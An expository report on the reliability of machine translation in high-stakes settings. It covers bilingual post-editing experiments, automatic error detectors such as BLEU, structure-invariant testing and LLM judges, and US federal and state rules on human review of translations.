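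Software could instead refuse to show a doubtful translation. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) cites earlier research in which users disliked this and preferred a warning, but adds that users who are warned need to know how to recover from the error. A doctor with an interpreter's phone number can act on a warning, but a traveller alone at a counter may have to use the doubtful translation anyway.

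### Bilingual reviewers miss errors too

People who know both languages are much better at noticing wrong translations, but they still miss some. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations, a task called post-editing. All of them worked on the same English social media posts and medical abstracts, which a neural system had translated into Italian or Dutch. The researchers had planted 13 critical errors in the translations, such as a missing negation, swapped numbers and wrong acronyms.

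Six editors, three for each language, worked without any aid and corrected the planted errors 44% of the time. All six removed an invented addition, but only three restored the missing negation and one fixed the swapped numbers. Three of the four wrong acronyms were not corrected by any editor. The editors were not medical specialists, and a wrong acronym can look right to anyone who doesn't know the subject.

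The other 18 editors saw highlights on suspicious words. The highlights came from the changes earlier human editors had made, from software trained to find errors, or from the translation system's own uncertainty. With highlights, editors corrected 60 to 63% of the planted errors. The uncertainty-based method marked the missing negation in both languages, but only two of the six editors who saw those marks corrected it.

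The results for the machine's own mistakes were less encouraging. Other translators examined 148 segments and counted the major errors, including serious style problems.

| Version | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's draft | 55 | 39 |
| Edited without highlights | 19 | 24 |
| Edited with highlights based on human edits | 6 | 32 |
| Edited with highlights from trained software | 28 | 30 |
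| Edited with highlights from the system's uncertainty | 42 | 18 |

Unaided review reduced major errors by about two-thirds in Italian and by less than two-fifths in Dutch. More errors remained in Italian when editors had automatic highlights, and the results in Dutch were mixed. Each figure for an edited version averages the work of three editors, so the differences may come from the editors rather than the highlights. These results suggest that professional review removes many serious errors but leaves a good number behind, and that highlights don't reliably change this.

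Most editors said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, although results on the planted errors suggest the highlights sometimes did. Several editors found them distracting. *TranslationCorrect* (2025) reports that reviewers felt less burdened when software suggested errors than when they worked in a spreadsheet. That is useful if reviewers still catch as many errors, which a measure of workload cannot show.

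Reviewers in ordinary work may be less careful than professionals in an experiment. *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), by the founder of the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), gives more detail on OKA's study of 119 Wikipedia articles, in which people changed 27% of the AI's text. The work covered ten language pairs and took 1,068 hours, about nine hours an article.

Between 5 and 6% of the errors changed the meaning, so a reviewer dealt with about 16 to 19 lesser errors for each one that changed it. All these figures count only errors that somebody corrected. If OKA's translators missed changes of meaning as often as Sarti's unaided editors missed the planted errors, they would have let more of them through to Wikipedia than they fixed. This comparison is rough, because the planted errors may have been unusually hard to find.

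The founder writes that well under 1% of OKA's 10,000 published articles were flagged for serious problems, and argues that widespread faults would have led to mass deletions. That is some evidence that serious faults were not widespread, but finding a mistranslation requires someone who reads both languages to compare the article with its source. He acknowledges that some translators "clearly hadn't read their own output", even though OKA requires them to review every sentence. According to OKA's *Instructions for editors*, its editors usually have no experience editing Wikipedia.

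### Fluency and time pressure

Better drafts could make review better or worse. According to OKA's founder, newer language models produced clearer drafts, so translators spent less time rewriting awkward sentences and more time checking facts and citations. A diligent reviewer may well work this way. But awkward wording also prompts reviewers to check the original, so they have less reason to check it when a draft reads smoothly.

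The experiments with people who read only the translation support this worry, but none of those on bilingual reviewers compared the same people on more and less fluent drafts. Even if reviewers became less vigilant, the final text could still improve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system makes 100 critical errors and reviewers catch 60, leaving 40. If a new system makes 20 and reviewers catch six, 14 remain. Readers are safer overall, but the review now removes 30% of the critical errors instead of 60%, and an institution that still counts on the old rate will be too confident in its reviewers.

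The evidence on time pressure is also indirect. Sarti and colleagues found no clear relationship between an editor's speed and how much the text improved. But their editors chose their own pace over two weeks, and a naturally quick editor is different from one who has three minutes to approve a military target. The quick edits of Somali discharge instructions in the hospital study are equally hard to interpret.

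OKA pays by the hour, without quotas or bonuses for volume, so the translators who didn't read their output had no obvious financial reason to rush. Removing that pressure evidently doesn't make everyone check. The founder found that unusually high output was sometimes an early sign of poor work. A hospital or immigration agency could look for the same sign by recording how long each review takes, since someone who approves a two-page statement in 40 seconds has not compared it with the original.

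### What makes a check effective

The experiments most strongly support requiring that whoever checks a translation knows both languages and can see the original. Xiao and colleagues showed their visitors the Spanish, but those who knew only some Spanish couldn't make good use of it. In the asylum cases, an interpreter who saw only the English statement would have been no more able than the judge to spot the errors. The acronyms that Sarti's editors missed suggest that people checking medical and legal texts also need to know the subject.

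A reviewer also needs enough time to look beyond the disputed word, as the Israeli intercept about payments showed. The time needed depends on the text. OKA's nine hours per article, for example, included checking citations, which a hospital leaflet doesn't have.

None of these experiments tested whether reviewers have the authority to stop a decision. Mehandru's physicians could withhold a translation by answering "no", and the researchers had told them to ignore lawsuits and regulations. In practice, a junior analyst who doubts a translation may have to delay a commander, and a nurse may have to keep a patient waiting for a bed. The translation also has to be checked before anyone acts on it, which did not happen in the Danish terrorism case.

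Reviewers must know that a machine produced the translation. The participants in these experiments all knew, which probably made them more suspicious than an official who receives a neatly typed English statement. The evidence that reviewers need to know therefore comes from incidents such as the unlabelled findings in Israeli commanders' reports. But the museum experiment showed that a label is not enough, because someone who knows that software translated a text may still have no way to judge it.

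### Checking some translations instead of all

There is too much machine translation for people to review all of it. At the speed of the editors in Brewster and colleagues' hospital study, checking the trillion words that Google's products translate each month would take roughly ten million people working full time. Researchers face the same limit with far fewer texts. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), which compares translation systems and groups of editors, calls human evaluation "time-consuming and cognitively demanding" and leaves several hundred edited texts out of its detailed analysis.

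Even where review is affordable, the checked translation may arrive too late, as it often does for hospital patients. Cost and delay make it impractical to require a person to check every translation, but they don't settle which translations a person should check.

An institution can choose which translations to check by the seriousness of the decisions that depend on them. Police know when a post is about to lead to an arrest, and a judge knows when a discrepancy is about to decide a case. They can recognize this without understanding the foreign language or trusting any software. But this method can miss harmful translations that look unimportant, such as a threat that software has turned into a remark about a rainbow.

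Quality estimation can also help choose which translations a bilingual reviewer should check. In Mehandru's experiment, sending the reviewer only the translations with the lowest label would have meant checking four of the 28 sentences and catching two of the nine risky ones. Sending everything below the top label would have meant checking 14 and catching seven, if the reviewer made no mistakes. Halving the work this way is a real gain, but two risky sentences would still have gone to patients with the top label. The researchers had chosen difficult sentences, so the proportions would differ in everyday use, and newer software may do better.

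Users who can't read the translation could also decide when to ask for help. Ki and colleagues had participants choose between sharing a translation as it was and sending it for bilingual review. Participants were worst at recognizing bad translations, which matters most for safety, though most of the aids improved their decisions.

Whichever method an institution uses, it also needs to check some of the translations that nobody flagged. OKA's experienced translators occasionally review samples of newcomers' work. A hospital could do the same by having a bilingual reviewer read a random sample of the leaflets its software had passed. In Mehandru's experiment, two of the 14 sentences with the top label were risky. At a similar rate, a sample of 50 would almost certainly reveal risky translations.

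## Automatic tests for dangerous errors, 2019 to 2026

A hospital that can't afford a bilingual reviewer for every leaflet could use software to pick out the translations most likely to be dangerous. Developers usually test a translation system by comparing its output with a human translation, known as a reference. In everyday use there is no reference, so the test has to work from the source text and the machine's translation alone.

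### A missing "not" and a harmless synonym

BLEU can rank a dangerous translation above a safe one, even with a reference translation for comparison. Its formula combines p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄, which are the shares of the translation's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference.

BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

B, the penalty for short output, is 1 if the translation has at least as many words as the reference. Otherwise it is e^(1 − r/c), where r is the number of words in the reference and c is the number in the translation. Suppose the reference is "You should not take this medicine with alcohol".

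| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | B | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should take this medicine with alcohol | 7 of 7 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.87 | 61 |
| You should not take this drug with alcohol | 7 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 59 |
| Do not drink alcohol while taking this medicine | 4 of 8 | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 1 | 0 |

The first translation scores highest even though it gives the opposite of the correct advice. Dropping "not" adds no wrong word and breaks only the runs of matching words that spanned it. Replacing "medicine" with "drug" adds an unmatched word and breaks more runs. The third translation is also correct, but it shares no three-word run with the reference, so its score would be zero. Developers often adjust the formula for single sentences so that such a translation scores slightly higher.

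BLEU works better as an average over thousands of sentences, where chance differences in wording matter less, but the average can't show which translation dropped a "not".

In *Cyber Risks of Machine Translation Critical Errors* (2024), Saadany, Tantawy and Orăsan tested BLEU and several other scores on real critical errors. They took 20,000 Arabic tweets that other researchers had labelled for signs of depression and suicidal thoughts, and translated them into English with Google Translate. They then ran the English through a classifier trained on about 150,000 Reddit posts to detect signs of mental illness. When the Arabic tweet was labelled "depression" but the classifier detected nothing, people checked the translation by hand. They found about 2,200 mistranslations and judged about 800 critical.

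Dialect caused about a third of the critical errors. The tweet "I want to die now" became "My father is now dead", because the Gulf Arabic for "I want" looks the same in writing as the standard Arabic for "my father". Grammar caused another quarter. One writer used the Arabic word for "no" for emphasis, so "I really want to commit suicide" became "I really don't want to commit suicide". A health service that monitored the English translations would miss both people. A third tweet, meaning "I want to die and be released", became "I want to die and kill you", which could lead police to treat a suicidal person as an attacker.

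On a scale from 0 to 1, these translations averaged 0.30 on BLEU, 0.56 on METEOR and 0.91 on BERTScore, which uses a neural network to compare the meanings of words. Saadany and colleagues concluded that such scores give false confidence. Their evidence is incomplete because they didn't score any correct translations for comparison. Also, an adjusted version of BERTScore gave only 0.51, and a developer who saw a BLEU score of 0.30 would be unlikely to think the system was flawless.

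Comparing the errors with each other is more convincing. On most of the metrics, errors that changed very little text, such as a deleted word or a wrong negative, got the highest scores.

### Structure-invariant testing

In *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, He, Meister and Su (2019) described a way to look for errors without a reference translation. They reasoned that if one word in a sentence such as "I live on campus with smart people" is replaced by another of the same type, the translation should normally keep the same grammatical structure.

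1. A program hides one noun or adjective, here "smart", and a language model suggests other words that fit the gap, such as "cute" and "tall".
2. The translation system translates the original sentence and all the variants.
3. A parser, which is software that analyses grammar, lists the relations between the words in each translation.
4. The program counts how many relations of each type were gained or lost compared with the translation of the original. If the total is above a chosen threshold, it reports the pair of sentences.

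Google Translate gave the "smart" and "cute" sentences the same structure in Chinese. It translated the "tall" sentence as "I live on campus, I am tall", and the program flagged that translation because its structure differed.

The researchers tested Google Translate and Microsoft's Bing translator on 200 English sentences from CNN's political and business news. Including variants, they translated about 2,000 sentences into Chinese. For Bing, the program flagged 100 of the 200 originals, and 70 of those flags were correct, meaning that the translation of the original or of its most divergent variant contained a real error. For Google, it flagged about 92, of which 64 were correct. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, was therefore about 70% for both. A stricter threshold raised Bing's precision to 86% but produced fewer flags.

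False alarms came from variants that made no sense, such as "on the fact" in place of "on the way", from parser mistakes, and from sentences that have two correct translations with different structures. The researchers checked only the sentences that the program had flagged, so nobody knows how many translation errors it missed.

Some of the errors the method found were serious. Bing dropped "to Congress" from a sentence about a man who had pleaded guilty to lying to Congress, so a crime sounded like a personal failing. But the method works by detecting inconsistency, so it can miss an error that a system makes consistently. In an example from He and colleagues, a father used Google Translate to read the Zurich zoo's website and read that children up to 15 got in free with ID. The translation had left out the words "on their birthday." If the software dropped those words from every variant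 too, the structures would match and the test would miss the error.

The test has the same difficulty with a word that the software always mistranslates, like the Gulf Arabic "I want", or like "search" when Google Translate rendered it as *buscar*. Replacing "car" with "truck" would still have produced *buscar*. A wrong drug name could also pass, because it only replaces one noun with another. The program varied only nouns and adjectives, so it didn't test changes to a verb, a number or a "not". A one-word caption, such as the greeting that led to the 2017 arrest, has no surrounding sentence to compare. The method also needs a reliable parser for the target language, which many low-resource languages lack.

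Structure-invariant testing is more useful to a developer than to a nurse checking a leaflet, because the errors it finds may be in variants of the leaflet's sentences rather than in the sentences themselves. Google, for example, translated the original phrase "bastions of privilege" correctly but made a mistake in the variant "prisoners of privilege". A developer can use such variants to correct the system. When He and colleagues retrained a small system of their own on corrected versions of 105 bad translations, it translated all 105 correctly. Its BLEU score on other text rose by only 0.13, so most of the gain was in the sentences it had just been trained on.

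### Back-translation

Translating the output back into English would have shown the trooper in Kansas that the request to search the car had become "Can I find the car". But back-translation misses an error when the second translation reverses it.

Suppose a leaflet says "Call the doctor if your stool is black", which can be a sign of internal bleeding. If the software translates "stool" as *Hocker*, the German word for the seat, the patient doesn't get the warning. But *Hocker* correctly translates back to "stool", so the back-translation matches the original despite the error. Most current systems would get this sentence right, but the same thing can happen with any English word that has two meanings with different translations.

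Using a different program to translate the text back into English wouldn't help here, because the English source is ambiguous. It helps more when the first program tends to make an unusual error that the second doesn't. Rewording the source is a better precaution, because "if your bowel movements are black" has only one meaning.

### Predicting which translations are wrong

To build quality estimation software, developers collect translations that people have scored and train a neural network to predict the score from the source and the translation. The network can then score translations that no person has checked. But it mainly learns to predict general quality, so it may give a high score to an otherwise excellent translation that reverses one instruction.

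In 2021 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly contests called shared tasks, held one for critical errors. *Findings of the WMT 2021 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2021) defined these as misleading changes of meaning that could have consequences for health, safety, reputation, religion, money or the law. The errors fell into five categories: hateful or violent language, health and safety risks, names, negation or sentiment, and numbers, dates and units. Three professional translators judged each translated sentence, and the majority decided whether it contained a critical error.

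The contest used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to measure how well a detector's yes-or-no answers matched the translators' judgments. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing about 0. The coefficient is hard to picture, but it becomes simple if the detector flags exactly as many sentences as really contain errors. The share of errors it catches is then

p + MCC × (1 − p)

where p is the share of sentences with a critical error. The share of its flags that are right is the same number. The last column applies this formula to the best result for each language.

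| English into | Sentences with a critical error | Best MCC | Errors caught, and flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 28% | 0.546 | 67% |
| Czech | 17% | 0.511 | 59% |
| Chinese | 16% | 0.353 | 46% |
| Japanese | 9% | 0.318 | 38% |

Even for German, the best detector would miss a third of the critical errors. Specia and colleagues noted that the results were worse where errors were rarer. In most practical uses, errors are rarer still. The sentences came from comments by Wikipedia editors, which the researchers expected to contain many insults and names.

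Training on the right kind of error makes a very large difference. In the practice results WMT published for English to German in its 2022 contest, one baseline caught about 16% of the critical errors and another caught 90%. The weaker one appears to be a general quality estimator with no training in finding critical errors, which *CometKiwi* (2022), a description of one team's entry, calls "constrained". But 90% is so much better than any result from 2021 that the practice errors were probably very similar to the training errors. A hospital can't count on its own errors being that similar.

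Negation errors remain difficult to detect automatically. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a study of manuals for farm machinery, cites a test in which a strong quality estimation model missed deleted negatives and words replaced by their opposites. It also reports that simple rules find errors in numbers and units with high precision. Such a rule lists every number and unit in the source and checks that each has a counterpart in the translation. A hospital could run one at almost no cost to catch a "micro" that had become "milli", though it would miss "stop taking" turned into "keep taking".

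### Invented text

Hallucinations, where the translation contains content that isn't in the source, should be easier to detect than a missing "not" because much more of the text is wrong. The 2021 contest counted hallucination as one way a critical error can arise but gave no separate results for it.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which software had to mark the exact letters that were wrong in a translation. In translations from English into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, human reviewers often marked the whole text as an error, often because the translation system had made it up. The marks were compared using F1, a score that is high only if a detector finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. A second reviewer's marks scored 93 out of 100 against the first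 reviewer's, while the best software scored 35.

For other languages the software did worse, but reviewers also agreed less. In Italian the best program scored about 12 and the second reviewer 31. In Chinese the second reviewer scored only 12. Reviewers often disagree about which words of a mostly good translation are wrong, so a low score in these languages doesn't prove that the software is useless. The Maasai result is more worrying because reviewers agreed easily.

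Lavie and colleagues also report that current evaluation software can still give good scores to fluent text that has little to do with the source.

### Language models as judges

A user can also ask a large language model to score a translation against its source. Early results were poor. *Lost in the Source Language* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 50 German translations that each contained a critical error. The models found most of the errors, but they also marked much correct text as wrong and had a more than one in four chance of overlooking important information in the source.

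The 2025 contest used newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, on harder texts. It tested how well each judge agreed with people on two tasks. In the first, choosing the better of two translation systems overall, GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 out of 1, the best result of any judge. In the second, deciding which of two translations of the same passage was better, or whether they were equally good, it scored only 0.489.

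A program given only the translation scored 0.494 on the second question. It could assess how well the text read but could not check it against the original. GPT-4.1 was given both texts and did no better. A hospital could therefore use such a tool to help choose between two translation programs, but should not rely on it to decide whether a particular leaflet is safe.

Some older metrics did better on single passages. chrF, which counts matching runs of letters, scored 0.554, but it needs a reference translation, so it can't be used at a bedside. Lavie and colleagues called the result surprising and could not fully explain it, though they had deliberately chosen long and difficult passages.

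They also tested how well software could recognize catastrophic translations, defined as those a human reviewer rated below 10 out of 100. The scores below are again F1 scores, for translations from English.

| Language | Second human reviewer | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 | Program given only the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98 | 84 | 77 | 76 |
| Serbian | 86 | 74 | 73 | 8 |
| Bhojpuri | 78 | 39 | 61 | 18 |
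| Icelandic | 46 | 54 | 49 | 26 |
| Estonian | 24 | 23 | 19 | 14 |
| Russian | 13 | 15 | 16 | 13 |

The last column shows the scores of a program that had no access to the translation. It still scored 76 for Egyptian Arabic, probably because so many of the translations were bad that flagging nearly all of them gave a good score. Claude 4's 77 for Egyptian Arabic is therefore much less impressive than its 73 for Serbian. The researchers also chose the best cut-off for each judge after seeing the answers, which a hospital could not do.

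"Catastrophic" doesn't always mean dangerous here. Many Egyptian Arabic translations got low scores because they were in Modern Standard Arabic, and many Serbian ones because they used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. A patient in Cairo or Belgrade could probably read them. Translations into Bhojpuri, which is spoken in India and Nepal, came out as a mixture of languages, which is a more serious failure.

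GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 are more than a year old, and newer models are probably better judges. But the choice of judge will still matter, even among capable models. *TQLite* (2026) compared several models on a 2022 test set. Gemma 3 27B matched or beat GPT-4o, while the Qwen 3 models did poorly. Gemma 3 27B is an open model, so a hospital could run it on its own computers without sending patients' details elsewhere.

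*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) reports that trained metrics perform poorly on Bhojpuri and Maasai, and that a language model's ability to judge a translation is limited by its ability in that language. Automatic tests are therefore often weakest for the languages that most need them. The paper calls human evaluation "indispensable".

It also warns that developers have tuned some translation systems to score well on the same metrics that then judge them. When Lavie and colleagues left out systems that were likely to have been tuned this way, agreement between COMET, a widely used metric, and human reviewers rose from 0.709 to 0.770. A hospital or police force should therefore ask a supplier which metrics it used in training, and give little weight to a high score on any of them.

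### One thousand sentences

Even a fairly good detector has to find rare errors among many good sentences. Suppose 20 of 1,000 translated sentences are dangerous, the rate clinicians found in Google's Spanish translations of discharge instructions in 2019. Suppose also that a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. That detector would be somewhat better than the best German detector of 2021, which, by the calculation above, would catch 67% and wrongly flag about 13%.

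| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged sentences contain dangerous errors, but the detector could still be useful to a hospital. A bilingual reviewer would read 114 sentences instead of 1,000 and could correct 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. About 1 in 220 of the unflagged sentences would contain a dangerous error, compared with 1 in 50 of all the sentences before screening. Because a missed error could injure someone and a false alarm takes only a minute or so to check, the hospital might sensibly set the detector to flag even more sentences.

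Holding back every leaflet that contains a flagged sentence would delay most leaflets. If flags fall at random, about 54% of leaflets as short as those in the 2019 study would contain at least one, as would 91% of leaflets with 20 sentences. To avoid this delay, the hospital would need a reviewer on call who can check a single sentence quickly, or an interpreter who can go over the flagged sentences with the patient by telephone.

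A police force that searches translated posts for threats has a different problem, because it acts only on translations that look alarming, and most of these may be wrong. In the invented example of a million monitored messages, the software made about 1,000 harmless messages look threatening and correctly translated only 90 real threats. A detector with the same rates would flag 800 of the 1,000 false threats and 9 of the 90 real ones. Of the 281 alarming messages left unflagged, 200 (71%) would still be mistranslations.

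An officer who treated the lack of a flag as confirmation would be wrong more often than right. The force could use the detector to decide which messages a linguist should read first, but not to justify an arrest.

### Testing for a stated use

Assurances about a system have to refer to a particular use. A hospital that wants to translate emergency instructions about medicines into Somali learns little from the claim that a system is 95% accurate. It could take several hundred of its own past instructions, have professionals mark the dangerous errors in the machine's translations, and measure what share of them the detector finds. That detection rate would be for the hospital's own language, texts and type of error. It would apply only to the software versions the hospital tested, so the test would have to be repeated after an update.

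Automatic tests make it easier to repeat the testing. Structure-invariant testing needs no new human translations, and in the 2019 experiment the whole process took about 25 minutes for Google Translate, nearly all of it spent waiting for the translations. If the test flagged many more possible errors after an update, the hospital could go back to its old method until somebody found out why.

Showing that the detector misses very little is harder. If 4 of every 886 sentences that pass are dangerous, a reviewer who read a random 50 of them would have only about a 20% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 660. If a small sample contains no errors, frequent failures are therefore unlikely, but rare ones are still possible.

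An average score can also hide the fact that a system works badly for one group of people. Suppose that 95% of the test sentences are in the standard language, with dangerous errors in 1% of them, and 5% are in a dialect, with dangerous errors in 30%. The average error rate is about 2.5%, which a hospital might accept, but the rate for dialect speakers is about twelve times that average. If the test set contains no dialect, the average is 1% and the results give no sign of the problem.

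Average scores also hide errors in rare words. A drug that occurs in one sentence out of 2,000 barely affects the score, even if the software gets its name wrong every time. The remedy is to test such words deliberately. WMT's contests invite researchers to build "challenge sets", which are sentences designed to expose particular weaknesses. A hospital's set could include every drug it prescribes, its staff's usual abbreviations, and pairs of sentences that differ only by a "not". A police force's set could include greetings, jokes and insults in local dialects.

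New slang is the hardest to cover because a test set contains only expressions that somebody has already thought of. If young people start using a word to mean "good", a system may translate it as a threat. A system that passed in January may therefore fail on the same people's messages in June, even if the software has not changed. Native speakers who use the same slang can add expressions as they appear, and testers can add every mistranslation that a patient, a suspect or an interpreter reports.

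## Rules on human review of machine translation, 2024 to 2026

Since July 2024, a federal rule has required American hospitals to have a qualified person check certain machine translations. The rule sets no maximum error rate and requires no test of the software.

The rule implements section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in health care on grounds that include national origin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats excluding people who know little English as national origin discrimination. According to the National Health Law Program (2025), an advocacy group, the rule covers virtually every organization in the health care system.

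### What hospitals must have checked

The current text is in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, part of the government's online collection of regulations. A qualified human translator must review a machine translation if any of these conditions is met:

- the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care
- accuracy is essential
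- the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language

Discharge instructions that name a drug and a dose would qualify, but directions to the car park probably would not. *AI In Healthcare Translation And Interpretive Services* (Nguyen, 2026) points out that many health care documents probably meet at least one condition.

Staff who know only English have to decide whether a text needs review, and they may not recognize difficult language. "Hold the kidney medicine" looks simple, but "hold" here means "stop taking" and could be mistranslated as "keep." A hospital would therefore be safer sending every discharge instruction and consent form for review than asking staff to judge each one.

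*Language Access Provisions of the Final Rule Implementing Section 1557* (2024), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to health care organizations, explains who counts as a qualified translator. Translators must have demonstrated that they can read and write both languages and translate accurately and impartially, including any specialist vocabulary. A bilingual nurse who only says she is fluent does not qualify. Translators must also follow professional ethics, including confidentiality.

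The provision sets sensible requirements for the reviewer but none for the review. A hospital does not have to set a minimum review time, record the corrections or keep a copy. It could comply even if its reviewers missed more than half of the critical errors, as professional editors working without aids did in one experiment.

For speech, however, the hospital must offer a qualified interpreter when a patient needs one, and the rule has no provision for using software and having someone review its output later. Nguyen thinks the rules don't clearly include or exclude AI. But an interpreter must follow ethical principles to qualify, and it is hard to see how an app could do that.

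HHS had asked for comments on an emergency exception for machine translation (Federal Register, 2024). The final rule lets an untrained adult interpret temporarily in an emergency, but it has no such exception for software. In its letter, however, HHS wrote that an ambulance technician with no other help may reasonably use machine translation while someone finds an interpreter. A qualified translator must then check the translation as soon as practicable. HHS does not mention in the letter that the technician would have to save the translation for this check to be possible.

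### What HHS declined to require

While HHS was preparing the rule, a commenter asked it to require human review of every machine translation. HHS declined, according to Nguyen, and also chose not to require hospitals to tell patients when they use machine translation. Seven months after publishing the rule, HHS advised hospitals in its nonbinding letter to warn patients of possible errors in any translation that does not need review. The warning has to be in a language the patient reads, and even then it doesn't show which sentence is wrong.

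HHS also declined to define the "reasonable steps" that hospitals must take to give patients meaningful access, so the rule is much clearer about checking translations than about providing them.

When a Somali-speaking patient leaves hospital at night, the hospital can argue that it took reasonable steps if an interpreter explains her English leaflet by telephone. If a nurse also gives her an unreviewed machine translation to keep, the hospital has broken an explicit requirement. Discouraging these translations is good for Somali speakers, because the software translated Somali badly in the Seattle study, but it may leave Spanish speakers worse off, because the software translated Spanish about as well as professionals did.

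Patients can complain to the department's Office for Civil Rights, and hospitals must publish instructions for doing so. When the office judges whether a hospital gave meaningful access, it must give substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient. It also considers how well the hospital's written procedures work.

Complaints are a poor way to find mistranslations because patients seldom know that a translation is wrong. The office would learn more by asking a hospital for all the translations it issued in a given week and the name of each reviewer. Hospitals would have to keep records of both.

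### Challenges to the rule and new state laws

In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against national origin discrimination. The provision on machine translation was still in the regulations on 20 July 2026.

Its legal basis has become less secure. On 24 July HHS removed liability for "disparate impact" from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the 1964 law against discrimination in federally funded programmes, according to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than others, even unintentionally. A hospital's practice of handing out bad Somali translations to save money would usually qualify.

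The change amends the Title VI regulations and leaves the wording of the section 1557 rule as it was. But section 1557 takes its ban on national-origin discrimination from Title VI, so a hospital accused of skipping human review might argue that the review requirement goes beyond what the law prohibits. It is uncertain how a court would rule.

Some states have added their own rules. Nguyen writes that Texas requires health care providers to disclose their use of AI in services or treatment. A California law, AB 3030, requires a disclaimer on AI communications if no person has reviewed them, but it doesn't require a review. AB 1242, a California bill that was pending in the state Senate in May 2026, would exclude AI without human review from the definitions of "qualified translator" and "qualified interpreter".

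Disclosure costs less than review and gives patients a reason to ask questions. But a hospital that meets AB 3030 by printing a disclaimer must still have critical texts reviewed under the federal rule.

### How federal agencies classify translation software

The section 1557 rule covers health programmes, so it would not have applied to the roadside searches or the asylum cases. Federal agencies follow government-wide instructions on AI from the White House Office of Management and Budget. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out the office's first detailed requirements. The Trump administration replaced them a year later with the Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025).

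Both memos include translation among the uses of AI that agencies must presume to be risky, but the wording differs in important ways.

| | 2024 memo | 2025 memo |
|---|---|---|
| Legally binding replies | Translation of official communication to an individual | Any translation |
| Interactions that directly inform an agency's decision | Live translation without a competent interpreter or translator present | Any translation |
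| How much the AI must matter | It controls or significantly influences the outcome | It is a principal basis for the decision |

Under the 2024 memo, the presumption did not apply to a live interview if an interpreter was in the room. The 2025 memo has no such exception, so its presumption covers those interviews too.

It may cover less in another respect, because a "principal basis" is a stricter test than a significant influence. An agency could argue that it refused an applicant because she was not credible, and that the translation was only background. This argument would be weak in a case like that of the Afghan woman whose "I" was mistranslated as "we", because that error was the reason the judge did not believe her.

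The 2025 memo sets the duties for systems rated high-impact, including testing before use, a written assessment of the system's effects, and offering an appeal. An agency that cannot inspect a commercial model can test it by submitting texts and examining the output. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were meeting these requirements, and they must stop using any system that doesn't comply. The requirements apply to the translation tool that ICE uses in interviews.

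The memo also requires human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", but it doesn't require the overseer to know both languages. An officer who speaks only English could do the job, although people who know only one of the languages are very bad at noticing fluent mistranslations. A critical translation needs both a qualified reviewer and tested software, but neither rule provides both, since the health rule is stricter about who checks a translation and the memo is stricter about testing.

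Small, short pilot programmes and intelligence agencies are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work, but the agency must publish a summary of each waiver as far as the law allows.

The memo also covers only AI that an agency, or someone acting for it, develops, acquires or uses. If an asylum seeker's friend translated her statement with a free app, the memo would not apply, even if a judge relied on the translation. The Afghan statement may have been translated this way, so even full compliance with the memo might not have prevented the error.

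### English as the official language

On 1 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order making English the official language of the United States. According to a Justice Department notice in the Federal Register (2025), the order revoked a 2000 order on access for people with limited English. It also directed the Attorney General to withdraw the guidance based on the 2000 order and issue new guidance.

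In the Department of Justice memo *Implementation of Executive Order No. 14,224* (14 July 2025), Attorney General Pam Bondi explained how agencies should apply the order. Agencies may keep services in other languages, but she encouraged them to consider which services could operate in English only. She also encouraged "responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine translation" to communicate with people who know little English.

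The memo does not explain what responsible use means or mention human review. Nextgov's *Justice pushes agencies to use AI-assisted translations, when offering them at all* (2025) contrasts this with the government's own guide to translation technology on digital.gov, which says a competent human translator should check all translations. The guide is broader than the health rule, which requires review only for some texts, but it is only advice. The Justice Department declined to comment to Nextgov on how agencies should reduce the risks.

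The budget office's requirements still apply to high-impact translation after the memo, however cheap the software is. But the memo gives agencies a reason to see translation mainly as an expense, and suggests that they consider spending any savings on English teaching. An agency that replaces translators with software also loses the people who could have checked the output.

The memo contains one instruction about accuracy. If an agency considers a service in another language critical to its mission, it should have the information translated accurately and add a note that the English version is authoritative. The note avoids disputes over which version counts, but it also puts the risk of translation errors on the reader. Someone who misses a deadline because the Spanish version gave the wrong date may learn that only the English date counted, even though she could not read the English.

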